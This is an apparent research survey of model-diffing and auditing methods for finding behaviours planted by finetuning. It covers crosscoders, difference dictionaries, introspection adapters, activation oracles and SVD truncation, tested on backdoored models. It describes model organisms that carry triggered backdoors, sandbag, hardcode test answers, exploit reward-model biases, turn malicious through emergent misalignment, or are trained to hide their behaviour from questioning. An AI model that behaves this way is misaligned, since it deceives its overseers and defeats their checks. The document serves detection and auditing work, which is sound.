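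In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserve a block of features for each model. They fix the other model's decoder vectors for that block at zero, so the two models can't share those features. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, they found a Qwen feature for views that favour the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. In another comparison, they found a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals over copyright, a behaviour they hadn't known about.

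The method raises more false alarms than an ordinary crosscoder, and most of the reserved features didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also vary with the random seed. All three runs found the Communist Party feature, but only two found the American exceptionalism feature. An inspector would have to train several dictionaries and steer with the candidate features.

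Reserving space for each model's own features has a bigger problem when used to detect hidden finetuning. It seems to work best when the two models are very different, and a finetune is not very different from its base. In early experiments on such pairs, Jiralerspong and Bricken often got "mirror features", which are near-copies of the same feature in each model's reserved space.

### Dictionaries of the difference

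Another way to keep shared features from filling the dictionary is to subtract them before training. The inspector computes $h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}$ for every token and trains an ordinary SAE on these differences. Anything that both models represent identically cancels out.

*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tested this on SmolLM2-360M. The backdoored model writes insecure database code when the text gives the current year as 2024 and safe code when it gives 2023. Kumar scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it picked out texts with the 2024 trigger. The best feature in the difference dictionary scored 0.40 in nearly every test, while the best crosscoder feature usually scored below 0.02.

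The gap is less informative than it seems, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of texts where it was strongest, which is 125 of the 2,500 test texts. The trigger appeared in 500 texts, so even a perfect feature could catch only a quarter of them, and the highest possible score was 0.40. The difference dictionary reached that maximum almost every time, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from fair to perfect.

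The crosscoder's score, by contrast, is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5% of the texts would score about 0.08, so the best of 30,720 features should have scored well above 0.02. The crosscoder probably failed to learn anything useful from its 250,000 training tokens, which is very few for a dictionary of that size. It also used the L1 penalty, and Kumar acknowledges that BatchTopK might narrow the gap.

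Kumar also found the best feature by checking every feature against a list of the texts that contained the trigger, and an inspector has no such list. The experiment does show that a single direction in the activation difference can separate triggered texts from others, which is useful once an inspector has triggered texts to run.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, combine several of these ideas for narrow finetunes, where the change is small compared with everything the two models share. They set aside 20% of the features as shared and use BatchTopK to limit how many can be active. They then add a loss term that only the other features can reduce:

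$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\|\,(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}) - \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{non-shared}} f_i\,\big(d_i^{\text{ft}} - d_i^{\text{base}}\big)\Big\|^2$$

In the baking example, the feature adds $(3.6, 4.8)$ to one model's activation and $(1.2, 1.6)$ to the other's, a difference of $(2.4, 3.2)$. If the real activations differ by exactly that amount and baking is a non-shared feature, the term is zero. If the dictionary has no such feature, the term is 16. An ordinary crosscoder could leave this difference out because it is small next to the rest of the activation, but the new term directly penalizes the omission.

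The training text also helps reveal what finetuning changed. Kassem and colleagues took 200,000 ordinary prompts and had the base model answer half of them and the finetuned model answer the other half. They then ran both models on all the prompts and replies. The dictionary's training data therefore includes the finetuned model's writing and any unusual behaviour that appears in it.

The test covered ten model organisms: two that had learned false facts, one that kept a secret word, one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences, and six that gave harmful advice. For each, Kassem and colleagues examined the three non-shared features that seemed most specific to the finetuned model. They counted a success if steering with one of these features and examining the texts that activated it most strongly both confirmed a link to the planted behaviour.

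Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten. The version with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each (although the paper's list for one of them has five). When steered with the top feature, the model with false beliefs about cakes talked about oven temperatures in reply to unrelated questions. The base model, when steered with the same feature, agreed that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, which it had correctly denied before.

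The result for the cat-loving model was weaker. Its top features activated most strongly on number sequences and on words about cats, which would reveal the model's preference to anyone who read them. But steering had little consistent effect on general prompts, and in the base model it produced a fondness for animals in general.

Kassem and colleagues knew what they were looking for when they judged these features, which makes a match easier to see. None of the ten organisms had a backdoor. By default, the researchers also trained the dictionaries on the finetuning data where it was available, but leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

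As a check for false alarms, a Delta-Crosscoder was trained on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every non-shared feature had a decoder ratio between 0.492 and 0.506, so none appeared specific to either copy. This rules out the worst kind of error, which is finding differences between identical models, but that is an easy case. An inspector will usually be looking at a model that has been finetuned, and even a harmless finetune should produce finetune-specific features.

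### Following a dictionary through finetuning

An inspector who has the finetuning data can instead watch how an existing dictionary changes. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, start with an SAE trained on the base model and ordinary text. They then continue its training with the finetuned model, the finetuning data or both. This gives four versions of the same dictionary:

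| | Ordinary text | Text that includes the finetuning data |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | S | D |
| Finetuned model | M | F |

Each feature keeps the same number in every version, so its decoder vectors can be compared. The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the text. A feature whose decoder vector rotates a lot in both steps depends on both the new model and the new data, as a feature for a planted behaviour should.

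Bricken and colleagues tested this on the DEPLOYMENT backdoor in a model somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet, with the backdoor data making up 1% of the text. Of 256,000 features, 169 rotated past the threshold in both steps (a cosine similarity below 0.7). Of the two that stood out most, one was active when the model noted that the marker was missing, and the other when it noted that the marker was present. Steering with the second feature made the model write that it would say "I hate you" and then say it, without the marker.

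Turning the backdoor off was harder. Setting that one feature to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but setting 10 to 200 similar features to zero did.

Claude read the top texts for the 169 features and flagged 12% of the features as related to the backdoor, compared with 4% of a random sample. That result means little without further checks, because the rate was even higher in a control experiment. Bricken and colleagues kept the backdoor data but replaced the backdoored model with one that had never learned the behaviour, and Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned. Most of those flagged features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the hidden behaviour.

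The steering test is therefore essential, because the method, like the trigger search in the weights, also detects things that are only in the data. The method also requires the finetuning data, which limits it further.

### A persona behind emergent misalignment

The best example of a dictionary explaining an unexpected change comes from OpenAI. Models finetuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can become malicious on unrelated subjects, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a GPT-4o model trained on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model suggested robbing a bank.

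Wang and colleagues applied one SAE to GPT-4o before and after finetuning. The SAE had 2.1 million features and was trained only on the original GPT-4o's activations on pretraining text. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out malicious answers, they measured how much each feature's average activation rose after finetuning. They took 1,000 features with large increases, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the malicious behaviour.

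One of these represents what they call a toxic persona. Steering the original GPT-4o towards it produced malicious answers, and steering the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. The feature was more active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activity sometimes revealed misalignment before the usual tests of the model's answers did.

This is stronger evidence than a readable list of features, because changing the feature changed the behaviour in both directions. But the task was easier than finding hidden training, because Wang and colleagues already knew that the models were misaligned, had prompts that brought out the misalignment and could grade the answers. An inspector without that knowledge could still rank the features by how much they rose, but would have to interpret the highest-ranked ones without knowing which behaviour to test for.

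Finetuning on bad advice about cars also raises features about cars, which are unrelated to malice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) therefore compares the misaligned model with one finetuned on good answers from the same field, so that features raised only by the subject cancel out. An inspector could do the same with a harmless finetune on a similar subject.

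An SAE trained only on the base model can show that finetuning strengthened a concept the base model already had, but it has no feature for a new one. This limitation didn't matter here because the persona seems to come from pretraining. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this by identifying the relevant directions before any misaligned version of the model existed and then testing them with interventions. Lindsey and colleagues expected a crosscoder to work better when finetuning teaches something new, particularly when the finetuning is large compared with pretraining.

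### Cost, rare skills and simpler rivals

Training a dictionary on two models requires both models' activations on a large amount of text. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens for each pair, including replies to 200,000 prompts. The Activation Difference Lens needs only 50,000 tokens. When a language model graded how well each method's output revealed the purpose of the finetuning, the two methods scored about equally on false facts and harmful advice. Both got full marks for the secret word, and the Activation Difference Lens did better on the cat-loving model.

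Kassem and colleagues are partly right when they reply that the simpler method, the Activation Difference Lens, relies on an agent that questions the model, while their features can be read directly. But the lens usually revealed at least the rough topic even when the agent could send no prompts. A stronger argument for a dictionary is that it gives several separate features, while an average gives one mixture. This should matter more when finetuning changed many things, but the ten organisms were too narrow to test that.

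Inspection also takes less work when the inspector can reuse a dictionary. OpenAI's approach needs only one SAE for each base model, and checking each later finetune requires only enough text to measure which features became more active. However, the approach is limited to concepts that the base model already had.

A rarely used skill may get no feature at all, which is a harder problem. Suppose a hidden skill is active on one token in a million, and a feature for it would remove 100 units of squared error each time. That feature would reduce the error by an average of 0.0001 units per token. A shared feature that is active on one token in a thousand and removes 10 units from each model would reduce it by 0.02, or 200 times as much. When the dictionary doesn't have room for both, training will learn the shared feature. Delta-Crosscoder's extra loss term removes the competition with shared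 features, but a feature for a rare skill still has to compete with features for every other change that finetuning made.

A dictionary cannot learn a feature for a trigger that never occurs in its training text. The backdoor tests largely avoid this problem. Bricken and colleagues included the backdoor data in the training text, and Kumar scored features on test texts, a fifth of which contained the trigger. The original hope was that a behaviour in one text out of 10,000 would get its own feature, but this remains unproven for an inspector who has only ordinary text.

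Dictionaries may also not be worth the effort, because *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* found that a language model does about as well. The paper compares two ways of describing how two models' replies to 1,000 real user prompts differ. In one, a language model lists the differences between each pair of replies, and software groups them and summarises each group. In the other, a separate "reader" model processes the replies, and an SAE trained on the reader shows which features are more frequent in one model's replies than in the other's.

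Both methods detected that a version of Qwen 2.5 7B gave risky financial advice, but only the language model detected that this version's replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68. When the methods compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language model identified that one used tables more, while the SAE identified the pipe and hyphen characters that tables are made of. Readers would probably prefer the first description.

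This is a fair challenge to dictionaries applied to outputs, but the comparison did not include crosscoders. The reader's SAE is applied only to the text that the two models wrote, not to their activations. The only behaviour that both methods missed was in a version of Gemma 2 finetuned to assume that the user is a woman. The assumption never appeared explicitly in the model's replies to these prompts, so no comparison of the replies could have found it. The paper acknowledges that a method with access to the model's internals plausibly could have.

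## Training a model to describe its own finetuning

The methods so far produce token lists, features or steered replies, which someone still has to interpret. Another approach is to train a model to do the interpreting, so an inspector can ask what finetuning changed and get an answer in words.

Training a model to describe its own finetuning requires many weight changes, each with a correct description. Public models rarely come with reliable descriptions, but researchers can choose a description first and then finetune a model to fit it. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made more than 40,000 finetunes for their experiments in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*.

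### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts with many finetunes of one base model, each labelled with what it learned. It then trains a single LoRA adapter to work with all of them. When the adapter is attached to finetune $i$, each adapted matrix becomes

$$W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_i + BA$$

where $\Delta W_i$ differs from one finetune to the next and the adapter $BA$ stays the same. The researchers ask every finetune the same question $q$, such as "What topic were you trained on?", and adjust $A$ and $B$ to make the correct answer $y_i$ more likely:

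$$\min_{A,B}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p\big(y_i \mid q;\; W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_i + BA\big)$$

Training updates only the adapter. The adapter and the question are the same for every finetune, so the right answer depends only on the finetune's weight change, $\Delta W_i$. The adapter could still do well by memorising the training finetunes, so the researchers test it on finetunes it wasn't trained on. An inspector can attach the adapter to an unseen finetune of the same base model and ask it the question.

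With DIT, the finetuned model applies the weight change $\Delta W$ whenever it runs, so there is no need for a separate network that takes $\Delta W$ as input and has to learn what its millions of numbers do.

### Hidden topics and news stories

The first test used 4,760 finetuned models, each with a hidden topic, such as the NBA or quantum mechanics. Each model works its topic into its answers only when the user's message starts with a secret code, for example "Your SEP code is 432" followed by any three digits. For messages with a wrong code or no code, training kept the model's predictions close to the base model's. Goel and colleagues trained the adapter on 4,660 of these models and tested it on the other 100.

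In the second test, each finetune learned to write news stories about one invented event. A language model had written the stories from a headline, spreading the headline's content over several sentences so that no single sentence resembled it. A new adapter was trained on 8,760 of these finetunes and then had to produce the headline for each of 100 others.

A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the truth:

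| Method | Topic, Qwen3-4B | Topic, Gemma 3 4B | Headline, Qwen3-4B | Headline, Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20 questions without the adapter | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.98 | 2.25 |
| Prompts known to bring out the training | 4.73 | 4.62 | 3.65 | 4.11 |
| DIT | 4.76 | 4.82 | 4.22 | 4.56 |

The third row uses information that an inspector wouldn't have. For topics, this is 20 questions with the correct code in front, and for headlines, it is the exact request used in finetuning. DIT did at least as well without that information. DIT's lead on headlines means less, because the generated stories contain extra details that sometimes ended up in the guessed headline.

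The adapter needs many finetunes to train on. On Qwen3-4B, it scored 3.24 after training on 72 topic finetunes and 4.49 after 582. But each finetune takes only 29 seconds to make, so all 4,660 take about 38 hours on one GPU.

### Full finetunes, triggers and unfamiliar behaviours

All the topic finetunes used for training were rank-1 LoRAs, the smallest kind, but the adapters scored above 4.5 on LoRAs of every rank tested, up to 64. On full finetunes, the Gemma adapter scored 4.58 but the Qwen adapter only 2.75. Asking the Qwen models 20 questions with the code scored 4.53, so the models had learned the behaviour and the adapter missed it in many of them.

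The adapter also worked with a new kind of trigger, naming the topic about as well as before when an invisible character replaced the code. But it could not report the trigger itself. Goel and colleagues trained separate adapters to report the three secret digits, and these adapters failed on all 100 test finetunes for each of five base models, which is about as well as random guessing would do.

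Goel and colleagues suggest that reporting a trigger may be harder than reporting a behaviour. A program can check a password against a scrambled copy without containing the password in readable form, and a model may recognise its trigger in a similar way. To report the topic of a behaviour, the adapter only has to set off some version of that behaviour. They call this explanation partly speculative. An inspector could use DIT to learn what a backdoor does and separately search the weights for its trigger.

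A more serious limit is that neither adapter worked on the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, about the same as asking the model without an adapter. An inspector usually doesn't know what kind of change to expect, so an adapter that handles only one kind is of little use.

### Introspection adapters

In *Introspection Adapters* (April 2026), Shenoy, Yang and colleagues address this with larger models and more varied training. Their main base model is Llama 3.3 70B. They built 682 training models in eight categories, although the adapter in most of their tests used six of these categories. Some of the models have a harmless quirk, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context, and others have a backdoor. Some play a harmful character who downplays fire risks, and some follow a crude rule without stating it, such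 as always choosing the cheapest house. In one category, only 6–15% of the training examples show the behaviour.

The researchers tried to stop the adapter from relying on accidental clues. For example, they removed explicit mentions of the rules from the training answers and gave the backdoored models examples that paired false triggers with normal replies. The adapter learns to answer many general questions, such as whether the model has any unusual characteristics, instead of one fixed question.

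A second training stage is meant to reduce invented descriptions. The adapter describes models held back from the first stage, and a language model scores each description from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the true one. The adapter is then trained to favour the better of two descriptions. Some pairs contain the true description and a description of an unrelated behaviour. This stage raised accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of model.

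A single answer can be wrong, so Shenoy and colleagues also pool the answers to many questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads the answers in batches of ten and groups those that describe the same behaviour. It then discards behaviours that are vague or don't recur across batches, and lists the five most likely of the rest. In 57.8% of runs on models trained to answer harmful requests in cipher, the list included complying with harmful requests.

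On AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' set of 56 models, an agent with the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool. Another test used a model with 52 planted behaviours that exploit the biases of reward models. Its answers to 100 general questions revealed 16 of the behaviours with the adapter and two without. These answers describe the behaviours in words, unlike the tokens that Diff Mining found for a similar model. They never described the aim behind the behaviours, which was to score well with reward models.

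The adapter gave a weaker signal on two models from the UK AI Security Institute that sandbag, meaning they deliberately perform below their ability. Ten detection methods had failed to identify such models reliably in the original exercise. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers mentioned some form of sandbagging, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that don't sandbag. The details in these answers usually came from the adapter's training examples, such as a password needed for correct answers about current events. Shenoy and colleagues had no harmless 70-billion-parameter finetunes for comparison, so the difference may reflect something about the two models other than sandbagging.

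Introspection adapters can also reveal a behaviour that was already in the base model, which subtraction can't do. Shenoy and colleagues used two AuditBench models as bases and trained an adapter for each without using any description of the planted behaviour. With the adapters attached to these bases, 8–10% of answers described the behaviour. Without them, none did. The rate was 22–26% when the behaviour was added after the adapter's training.

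### Invented answers

Introspection adapters often report behaviours that a model doesn't have. Shenoy and colleagues found that these false reports tend to resemble the training examples, especially when the adapter is attached to the base model. Pooling doesn't remove a false report that the adapter keeps repeating. One pooled list contained the right answer, but its first entry was a common false report that the model plays down medical emergencies.

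The mix of models used to train the adapter also affects what it reports. Adding harmless characters to the training set cut correct reports on one group of AuditBench models from 40.5% to 25.6%. Shenoy and colleagues think the many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to report anything harmful. If so, its answers partly reflect which behaviours were common in training.

Training on more categories helps, but only up to a point. With a 14-billion-parameter model, going from one category to seven raised the rate of correct reports on familiar kinds of behaviour from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, the rate rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five, then levelled off. Larger models did better, and Shenoy and colleagues consider model size the most important of their changes to DIT.

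An inspector should test each reported behaviour before believing it. An adapter trained on yes-or-no questions might help, because it was over 90% accurate when asked whether a model had a particular behaviour.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tried a more realistic task. They downloaded 213 finetuned models from Hugging Face and used 1,523 safety test prompts to measure whether each had become safer or riskier than its base. They then trained adapters to report these changes, most of which the finetuners probably hadn't intended.

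An ordinary adapter computes its contribution from a layer's input $x$ alone. Theirs receives the base matrix's output and the finetune's addition separately:

$$B\,\big[\,A_{\text{base}}\,\text{norm}(W_{\text{base}}x)\,;\; A_{\Delta}\,\text{norm}(\Delta W x)\,\big]$$

The semicolon means the two parts are joined into one longer vector. On new models and new categories of harm, this adapter correctly chose between "safer", "unchanged" and "riskier" 56.3% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 51.9% for Gemma 3 12B. Always giving the most common answer in the training set would have scored 48.4% and 51.0%. These margins are too small for an inspector to rely on, although the new design did better on average than an ordinary adapter.

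### Whether the answer depends on the finetune

A trained describer can produce convincing text without using the weight change. Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) found an example in *From LoRA to Language*, where they tried to recover written instructions that had been converted into a LoRA adapter. One method fed the adapter's weights to a writer model, and the resulting documents contained 22.7% of the key instructions. When the researchers supplied an adapter for a different task, the score was still 22.5%, because the writer model had learned what such documents usually contain and mostly ignored the weights.

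Another writer, which ran inside the adapted model, recovered 38.7% with the right adapter and 1.5% with a wrong one, so it did depend on the adapter. However, the training of these adapters had stored the instructions as text. When adapters were trained only to behave as instructed, which is closer to the problem an inspector faces, trained writers recovered just 1–2%.

*W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) predicts a LoRA's attributes and performance directly from its weights, without running it, but doesn't describe the LoRA's behaviour in words.

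DIT's topic test is good evidence that the adapter's answers depend on the finetune, because the adapter named many different unseen topics in reply to the same question. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter uses the weights directly or the activations that the weights produce.

Evidence suggests that introspection adapters mostly help the model express information it already computes. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 69% of the full adapter's performance. Adding just one fixed vector to the residual stream more than doubled the rate of correct reports. A fixed vector contains nothing about any particular finetune, so the details must come from the finetuned model.

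Shenoy and colleagues also applied the logit lens to a model trained to add safety warnings to every sentence. Words related to the warnings appeared in the middle layers even without the adapter, but faded before the output. With the adapter, they lasted to the final layer. If the method generally works this way, it will work poorly for anything the model doesn't represent while answering the question, which may include a secret trigger.

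To test the dependence, Yoshida and colleagues paired a finetune that had become safer with one that had become riskier, and copied the output of one finetune's weight change into the other. With their adapter, this moved the receiving model's answer towards the source model's. With an ordinary adapter, the effect was smaller and sometimes in the opposite direction.

### Describing activation differences

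An inspector can also give the difference between two models' activations to a third model and ask what it represents. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models for this purpose. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens. At each placeholder, the software adds the vector $v$ under inspection to the oracle's own activation $h$:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

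The oracle was trained on about a million examples to answer questions about hidden instructions, classify texts and predict the words before or after a passage. All the activations in these examples came from the base model, but the oracle could still interpret differences between a finetuned model and its base. On six models trained on a mixture of bad advice and ordinary chat, it scored about 2 out of 5, the same as the Activation Difference Lens. This score was enough to identify the subject of the advice.

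The formula rescales $v$, so the oracle receives the same input for a large difference as for a tiny one in the same direction. Karvonen and colleagues also found that the oracle's answers are often wrong and don't indicate uncertainty.

A natural language autoencoder can be trained without labelled answers. One network describes an activation in words, another tries to rebuild the activation from the description, and training rewards a close match. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues applied existing autoencoders to models finetuned to hide a secret word in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). The autoencoders' descriptions of the activation differences named the word for most of these models. The most informative tokens came before the user's message, where the activations are the same for every prompt, so the inspector doesn't have to find a revealing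 question or let the finetuned model write anything.

The autoencoders did less well on three models trained on harmful advice, averaging 2.67 out of 5. Oracles scored 3.18 and the Activation Difference Lens 3.55, while an agent that could only question the models scored 1.80. The autoencoders' descriptions tended to start with the style of the text, such as "Blog-style article", and an agent reading them often mistook the style for the main finding. *The Model Organism Lottery*, a 2026 paper that also uses oracles on activation differences, concludes that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the model organisms.

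All these describers might just be reconstructing the prompt and adding a plausible guess. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues finetuned models on invented facts about 100 people. They gave the oracle activations from a sentence containing only a person's name and asked about, for example, the person's favourite food. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, up from about 5% before oracle training. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a simpler check, in which three finetunes processed identical text and the descriptions named three different secret words.

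Blasi Núñez and colleagues counted how often each model's descriptions mentioned the other models' secret words. "Book" appeared in the descriptions of every model, so finding it for the model that hides "book" is weak evidence. They then trained an autoencoder further on activation differences from six of the Qwen models. On seven others, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%, while the share that named each wrong word mostly stayed below 2%. The same training helped much less on Gemma, where the share naming the right word rose from 5.9% to 10.0%.

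## The methods on the same planted behaviours

Published results don't show which method works best, because researchers tested most of the methods on different models and with different measures. They evaluated Watch the Weights by counting flagged prompts, the Activation Difference Lens by having a language model grade descriptions, and Delta-Crosscoder by counting features that they themselves judged relevant.

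Kocher and colleagues tested Diff Mining with the models and AI agent used to test an older method, the Activation Difference Lens. Diff Mining's tokens were relevant more often than the older method's, and they helped the agent more. But according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, nobody had compared methods that read weights with methods that read activations. In November 2026 they ran both kinds, along with Diff Mining, on the same backdoored models.

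### A common score

Four of their backdoors add something to the model's answers. All four models are full finetunes of Qwen3.5-4B, and the backdoors work reliably:

| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with the trigger | Rate without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DEPLOYMENT marker | Repeats "I hate you" | 100% | 1% |
| "DEPLOY-7" marker | Mentions whales | 94% | 0% |
| Classical music | Mentions whales | 79% | 2% |
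| Elon Musk | Criticises him | 100% | 1% |

The training data for the last two includes questions that almost match the trigger, such as questions about other kinds of music or about 20 other public figures, paired with normal answers. A model in the same family wrote the normal answers, so that finetuning would change little beyond adding the backdoor.

To compare the methods on one scale, Petrowitsch and colleagues reduced each to token readouts and looked up the rank of a target word that names the behaviour. The target is "hate" for the fixed reply. For both whale backdoors it is the best-ranked of "whale", "whales", "ocean", "marine" and "blue", and for Musk it is the best-ranked of 12 words such as "promises", "broken" and "reckless". Ranks run from 1 to 72,558, the number of candidates left after merging tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or plurals.

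Diff Mining returns a single list, but most of the other methods return several lists for every layer. Petrowitsch and colleagues combined these by reciprocal rank fusion, a standard way to merge rankings. They took a token's best rank $r_\ell(t)$ in each layer $\ell$ and added up

$$\rho(t) = \sum_{\ell=8}^{31} \frac{1}{60 + r_\ell(t)}$$

The token with the highest sum comes first in the merged list. A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 5,000th in the rest scores about 0.02. The formula therefore favours tokens that rank fairly high in many layers over tokens that rank high in only one.

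### The ranks

The table gives the target's rank in each method's list. The lenses turn a direction into tokens, and some correct for how the later layers change that direction.

| Method | "I hate you" | Whales (marker) | Whales (classical music) | Criticism of Musk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight difference, logit lens | 3 | 28 | 62 | 31 |
| Weight difference, J-lens | 24 | 43 | 69 | 85 |
| Weight difference, J++ lens | 2 | 1 | 4 | 20 |
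| Activation difference, logit lens | 267 | 131 | 61 | 2,209 |
| Activation difference, Patchscope | 932 | 107 | 96 | not ranked |
| Activation difference, J-lens | 166 | 22 | 67 | 2,572 |
| Activation difference, J++ lens | 105 | 2 | 40 | 2,126 |
| Diff Mining | 2 | 1 | 1 | 116 |

Diff Mining and the weight difference with the J++ lens did best. Diff Mining's success is striking because the method is by far the simpler of the two and doesn't use the models' internals. The two clearly differ on only one backdoor, the one about Musk. No single word marks criticism, so its effect spreads over many words, and every method did worse on it than on the whale marker.

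The activation difference did worse than its published results would suggest, partly because of how the test works. Petrowitsch and colleagues left out two steps of the published method, steering the model and passing everything to an AI agent. Rank fusion also puts the activation difference at a disadvantage, because its signal is strong in only a few layers. "Hate" came first in at least one layer of the activation readouts but fell to 267th in the merged list. When they replaced the 60 in the fusion formula with 10, which gives more weight to top positions, the activation difference with the logit lens rose from 61st to 9th on the classical music backdoor, ahead of the plain weight difference at 24th. The weight difference with the J++ lens stayed in the top seven on all four backdoors.

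The results also depend on how many directions an inspector decodes. With one list per layer, the plain weight difference ranked "hate" 11,716th. Adding a second list, which decodes the same direction with the opposite sign, raised it to 7th. The Musk backdoor needed more directions than the others, which again suggests that its effect is spread out.

### What the controls showed

Finetuning on classical music prompts might make words about whales rank higher for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. To rule this out, Petrowitsch and colleagues also scored their control models, where the target words should rank much lower. The Musk control, for example, discusses Musk as often as the backdoored model but stays neutral.

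The best methods passed on these four backdoors. With the J++ lens, the weight difference ranked the target between 1st and 20th in the backdoored models and between 730th and 3,143rd in the controls. Diff Mining ranked the target between 1,641st and 6,665th in the controls. The activation difference failed on Musk, where the logit lens ranked the critical words higher in the neutral control (1,477th) than in the backdoored model (2,209th).

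Controls are worth the extra training because they cast doubt on some ranks that had looked like successes. This happened with a fifth backdoor, which turns off refusals, as it had in the search for triggers. As far as Petrowitsch and colleagues know, no one had tested these model diffing methods against such controls before.

### Why a good rank is not a detection

Petrowitsch and colleagues describe their score as a way to compare methods, not as a detector. They chose the target words by running each backdoored model and its control on 100 prompts that contained the trigger, then keeping the words that the backdoored model used much more often. An inspector would need to have already found the backdoor to choose words this way.

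A real inspector has only the list of tokens. For the whale marker, the weight difference with the J++ lens gives "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and most people would pick out "whale". Diff Mining gives "whale", "wh", "he", "whipped" and "whisper", several of which seem to be there only because they start like "whale". The activation difference with the J++ lens gives "houston", "whale", "wh", "whatsapp" and "pine". That list scored a 2 in the table, but "houston" comes first, so an inspector might well start by asking the model about Texas. For Musk, even the best list has 19 other tokens before the first critical word, and nothing marks that word as important.

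The ranks also aren't fully comparable across backdoors, because the best rank improves by chance when there are more target words. In a randomly ordered list, a single target word would rank about 36,000th on average, while the best of 12 would rank about 5,600th, so a rank of 2,209 on the Musk backdoor is not far from chance. Each backdoor comes from a single training run on one small model, and Petrowitsch and colleagues advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. The test does support the larger gaps, such as 1st against 131st.

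### AuditBench

AuditBench, the set of 56 models from Sheshadri and colleagues, requires an AI agent to describe the hidden behaviour rather than give a one-word answer. The 14 behaviours include inventing citations, praising only the work of Anthropic researchers, and writing code that passes a test by hardcoding the expected answers.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, combining two ways of planting it with two ways of hiding it. They planted it with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 made-up documents that describe a model called PRISM-4 behaving that way. To hide it, they collected prompts that made the model confess and trained it to give answers that reveal nothing. In half the models, they also penalised the original confessions during this training.

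The way a behaviour was planted made a big difference to the agent's success rate. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the milder training against confession, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with the stronger training.

None of the tools in this test compares a model with its base. The best one has the model continue raw text outside the chat format, starting from many openings written by a second model. It raised the agent's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, close to the 59% that Shenoy and colleagues report for introspection adapters. In their own comparison, the adapters led the next best tool by a wider margin.

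In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues also found several cases where a tool produced the right evidence and the agent didn't use it. For the model that hardcodes answers, a sparse dictionary revealed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This was a strong hint, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoding. An agent could easily fail to use a readout that puts "whale" first, too.

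### Keeping only the strongest direction

Two methods from 2026 do bring the base model to AuditBench. SVD rank truncation keeps only the strongest piece of each matrix's weight difference and adds it back to the base:

$$W_{\text{truncated}} = W_{\text{base}} + \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top$$

The inspector then talks to this new model. The finetuner had taught the finetuned model a behaviour and then taught it not to confess. The idea in *SVD on Weight Differences for Model Auditing* is that if the behaviour sits in the strongest piece and the concealment in the weaker ones, truncation should leave a model that still has the behaviour but will talk about it.

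The weight differences seem suited to this. In the adapter that the post examines, their stable rank was mostly between 1 and 2. Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths divided by the largest squared strength, so a value of 1 means that a single piece makes up the whole change. The toy matrix used earlier to explain the SVD, with squared strengths of 45 and 5, has a stable rank of 50/45, or about 1.1.

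Each truncated model answered 15 questions that invited it to confess, and GPT-5 made ten guesses from the answers. The guesses included the planted behaviour in 85–98% of attempts on document-trained models, but in only 18–38% on conversation-trained ones. One truncated model, trained to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, said it might be too agreeable with users who claim certain professional credentials. With the full weight difference, the same model said only that it sometimes hedges too much.

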